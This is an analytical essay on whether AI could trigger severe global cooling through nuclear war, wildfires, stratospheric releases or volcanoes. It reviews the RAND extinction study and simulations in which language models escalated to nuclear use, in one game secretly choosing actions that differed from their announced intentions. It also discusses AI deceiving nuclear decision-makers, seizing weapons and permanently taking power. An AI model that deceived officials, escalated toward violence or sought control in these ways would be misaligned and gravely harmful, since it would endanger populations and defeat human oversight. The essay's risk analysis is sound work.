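In climate simulations, 5 Tg of soot in the upper air cools the globe by a little over 1 °C, and 150 Tg cools it by about 8 °C. An AI system could conceivably help put particles there by contributing to a nuclear war, starting wildfires on a huge scale, organizing a deliberate release, or triggering an eruption.

Nuclear war needs the least new material, because the warheads and the burnable cities already exist, but producing enough soot would take many explosions. The disputed estimate of 5 Tg of soot assumes 100 weapons on crowded city centers, and the 150 Tg case assumes thousands. Even at the high rate behind the 5 Tg estimate, one Hiroshima-sized weapon produces only 0.066 Tg. An AI system would therefore have to control many weapons itself or get people to use theirs.

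### Misleading or hurrying the people in charge

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind Vermeer's article. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, quotes two nuclear dangers that the RAND report takes seriously. An AI system might deceive people authorized to use nuclear weapons, or take control of the weapons without permission.

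An AI tool could provoke an attack without access to a launch system, by producing false intelligence that convinces one government that another is about to attack. It could do this by mistake as easily as by design. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials may come to rely on such tools so heavily that they follow the advice with little thought. The advice would then in effect determine what order a human gave.

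Armed forces already use AI close to this point. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp explain that AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used it for the first two in recent operations in Iran. AI is therefore more likely, for now, to affect leaders' beliefs than the operation of missiles.

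The false picture would have to survive checks by people and sensors that don't depend on the same AI. Fakti.bg's Bulgarian news report *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* recounts several Cold War cases in which early-warning systems wrongly reported nuclear attacks and human judgment prevented a response. The first use of a nuclear weapon would also have to escalate into an exchange that burned many cities. The AI's part in the war might never be discovered, because a deliberately misleading assessment looks much like an honest mistake.

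### Language models in simulated crises

Several groups have tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of dealings among eight invented countries, with the same model running all eight in each simulation. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

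In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with newer models. Two of them played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

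| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out war, the outcome most likely to burn cities on a large scale, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. No model made a concession, even when losing.

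Time pressure seems to have strongly affected GPT-5.2, which used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is a reason to worry about hurried crises, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

The rules probably account for much of the violence. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game outright. The scoring counted territory and lost forces but not dead civilians. One leader's profile also described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The study had no human comparison group, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

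A different kind of test found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked them to choose a recommendation from a fixed list. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

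Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of single choices. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use per game would be

$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\%$

Reaching 95 percent would take a rate of about 9 percent per choice. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the game's rules and from crises that built up over many turns. By the same calculation, a low rate per answer isn't very comforting if officials consult a model dozens of times in one crisis.

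The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Language may matter as well. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

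These experiments make it plausible that a language model would suggest nuclear threats to a leader in a crisis, but not that the leader would follow the suggestion. None of them estimates how likely a war is.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. India repeated the principle at the United Nations on October 19, 2026, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

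In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." This rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but not one that gives a president a false warning. The policy of France and the United Kingdom goes further, keeping humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American arms control officials, presents the US agreement with China as only a starting point.

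Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons, including any AI in it, and warns that AI could shorten the time for a response and produce misleading outputs. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), and the United States voted against it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. These states have accepted the principle of human control in their own statements, but not the resolution's broader demand.

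### If a machine controlled the weapons

An AI system could gain control of nuclear weapons by breaking in, or a government could give it control. A break-in would have to get past the security of nuclear forces that nine governments built separately and guard more closely than almost anything else. To produce 5 Tg of soot, the system would need to control at least dozens of weapons, and probably hundreds.

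A smaller break-in could still be disastrous if the country under attack struck back. Most of the smoke would then come from weapons that people chose to fire, so the outcome would again depend on what leaders believed. Early-warning systems would probably detect a missile launch within minutes, though they couldn't show who or what had ordered it.

Governments may have a motive to hand some control of nuclear weapons to automated systems. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, so a person still made the final decision. A fully automatic system would make a threat to retaliate harder to dismiss, because the leader could no longer back out.

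The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that humans controlled the threatened strike, and others read that an automated system did. Fakti.bg reports that members of the public were over 13 percent more likely to believe the automated threat, and that members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to favor abandoning Estonia's defense. The effect is modest, but it suggests that a government could gain something from automating a threat or pretending to.

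### Mass wildfires

Burning a million square kilometers of forest would put perhaps 6 to 15 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere if the fires behaved like Australia's in 2019–20. That would be enough to dim the Sun for some months about as much as Pinatubo did. Even if an AI system caused far more fires than usual, it could not control the weather that lifts smoke above the rain, so most of the extra smoke would probably stay low.

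Satellites would detect the fires within hours, and the pattern would be hard to mistake for an ordinary fire season. Firefighters could not stop all of the fires, but the AI system would have to keep causing them for years to keep the sky dim.

### Releasing particles on purpose

Proposals to reflect sunlight give a rough idea of how much material cooling would require. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had cowritten the 1982 paper on forest fires after a nuclear war, suggested that 1 to 2 Tg of sulfur a year could offset part of global warming.

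If a cloud like Pinatubo's were permanent, each watt per square meter lost to it would eventually cool the planet by about 0.75 °C. At that rate, the releases that Niemeier and Timmreck simulated would, after decades, cool it by roughly 1.5 °C with 10 Tg of sulfur a year, 4 °C with 45 Tg and 6 °C with 100 Tg. Severe cooling would therefore take at least 20 times as much sulfur as Crutzen proposed, or more than half of the roughly 80 Tg that the world produces each year. It may be impossible with sulfur if the much lower limit that Kleinschmitt and colleagues found is right. Soot cools more per ton, but matching even the smallest standard war scenario would still mean lifting millions of tons into the stratosphere.

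The sulfur also has to keep coming. In Niemeier and Timmreck's model, a release of 10 Tg a year keeps 6.4 Tg aloft, which implies a residence time of

$\tau = \dfrac{M}{R} = \dfrac{6.4\ \text{Tg}}{10\ \text{Tg per year}} \approx 0.64\ \text{years}$

Stopping the supply would be enough to end the cooling, because only about a fifth of the sulfur would remain a year after the last release, and about 4 percent after two years.

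An AI system could hardly cause such cooling in secret. Satellites tracked the smoke of August 2017 for more than eight months, though it totaled only 0.1 to 0.3 Tg. A program of 45 Tg of sulfur a year would need so many mines, factories and transport links that thousands of people would know about it. AI might more plausibly do harm by mismanaging a program that governments already ran. Even then, the program's operators would have to keep delivering many times the planned amount while temperatures fell.

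### Setting off a volcano

Michael Cassidy, Anders Sandberg and Lara Mani argue in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (2023) that people have already altered some volcanic systems, both deliberately and by accident, and that fairly small technical advances could extend this ability. Their claim that people can have some influence on volcanoes is reasonable, but causing a huge eruption on demand would require far greater control.

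Pinatubo erupted about 5 km³ of magma. Cooling that much rock by 1,000 °C releases roughly as much heat as 3,000 megatons of TNT, or 60 times the largest nuclear test. No outside trigger could supply that much energy, so a trigger could only release what a volcano had already stored. Geothermal drillers have hit magma by accident in Iceland and Hawaii without starting a major eruption.

Few volcanoes are likely to be ready at any given time. The ice cores suggest that an eruption with a stronger effect than Tambora's happens about once every 625 years. If a trigger could bring an eruption forward by at most $t$ years, the average number of suitable volcanoes in the world is

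$N = \dfrac{t}{625}$

If $t$ is 10 years, $N$ is 0.016, so the chance that even one such volcano exists is less than 2 percent. For an even chance, the trigger would have to work on volcanoes more than 400 years away from erupting. An AI system would also have to identify the right one, which volcanologists cannot do.

Triggering an eruption would have a limited effect on climate, since even Tambora cooled northern summers by no more than about 1 °C. Major engineering work on a volcano would be easy to notice, but it might be hard to prove afterwards that the work had caused an eruption.

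### RAND's test of the extinction claim

Vermeer's team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they found both pathogens and the mass production of very strong greenhouse gases to be plausible extinction threats, though the gases would heat the planet rather than cool it. They ruled out nuclear war as an extinction threat, even if all of the roughly 12,000 warheads were used.

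The team's comparison with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is correct, but it is a weak test. If 4,400 weapons made 180 Tg of soot, as in the 2008 estimate, 12,000 would make about 490 Tg at the same rate, roughly a thirtieth of the 15,000 Tg estimated for the impact. But an even layer of a few hundred teragrams might be enough to stop photosynthesis, so a war could darken the world with far less soot than the impact produced. The better reason for RAND's verdict is that 490 Tg is surely too high. The additional weapons would mostly hit smaller towns or ground that had already burned, and many warheads in the stockpile aren't ready for use. Even without those corrections, using the lower emission factor for burning buildings would reduce the total to about 190 Tg.

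RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of wiping out humanity
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed

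Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But a system could darken the sky without them by misleading leaders into a large war. It wouldn't have to aim for extinction, control a single weapon or outlast its makers. RAND's finding is therefore a poor guide to the risk of severe cooling. Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, whereas a nuclear war could.

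### Does a lasting loss of control change the answer?

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND judged each threat as a single event. The RAND report says that "a single nuclear winter" is unlikely to cause extinction, but an AI system that had permanently taken power could act repeatedly. The Observatory also argues that taking power requires far less killing than extinction does. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered.

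Rotterdam is a poor measure of the force required, because a German army had already invaded. But the broader objection is sound, because humanity would not necessarily be safe after surviving one catastrophe if people could never regain control.

For smoke in particular, repetition is much harder than the objection suggests. Plants roughly break even with 400 Tg of soot aloft. With a residence time of 3.5 years, keeping that much in the air would take

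$R = \dfrac{M}{\tau} = \dfrac{400\ \text{Tg}}{3.5\ \text{years}} \approx 114\ \text{Tg per year}$

This is equivalent to a 150 Tg war every 16 months. At 4,400 weapons per war, the present stockpile would not be enough for three such wars. Burnable material is also limited. All of it in the developed world of 1980, about 11,400 Tg, would produce only about 230 Tg of soot at 20 grams per kilogram. It can burn only once, so continuing would require building new cities as well as new warheads.

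A commenter on the Observatory's post argued that losing control to an AI wouldn't make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The reply was that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and that the AI would have unlimited time. This may be right, and it makes a permanent loss of control look more dangerous, but such a ruler would have no need for a nuclear winter, so the argument doesn't make one more likely.

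An AI system that depended on industry would also have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. It would need electricity, replacement chips, and the factories and workers that supply them. A war that produced 150 Tg of soot would destroy many of the cities where those factories and workers are, cut the sunlight reaching solar panels by more than half for years, and leave most of the workers without food. The system could benefit only if machines already maintained its power supply and hardware without human help, which is close to RAND's fourth requirement. Until then, it would gain more from threatening such a war than from starting one.

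However, self-interest does not protect against error. A threat meant only to intimidate can still start a war, and an analysis tool that mistakes an exercise for an attack has no self-interest to restrain it.
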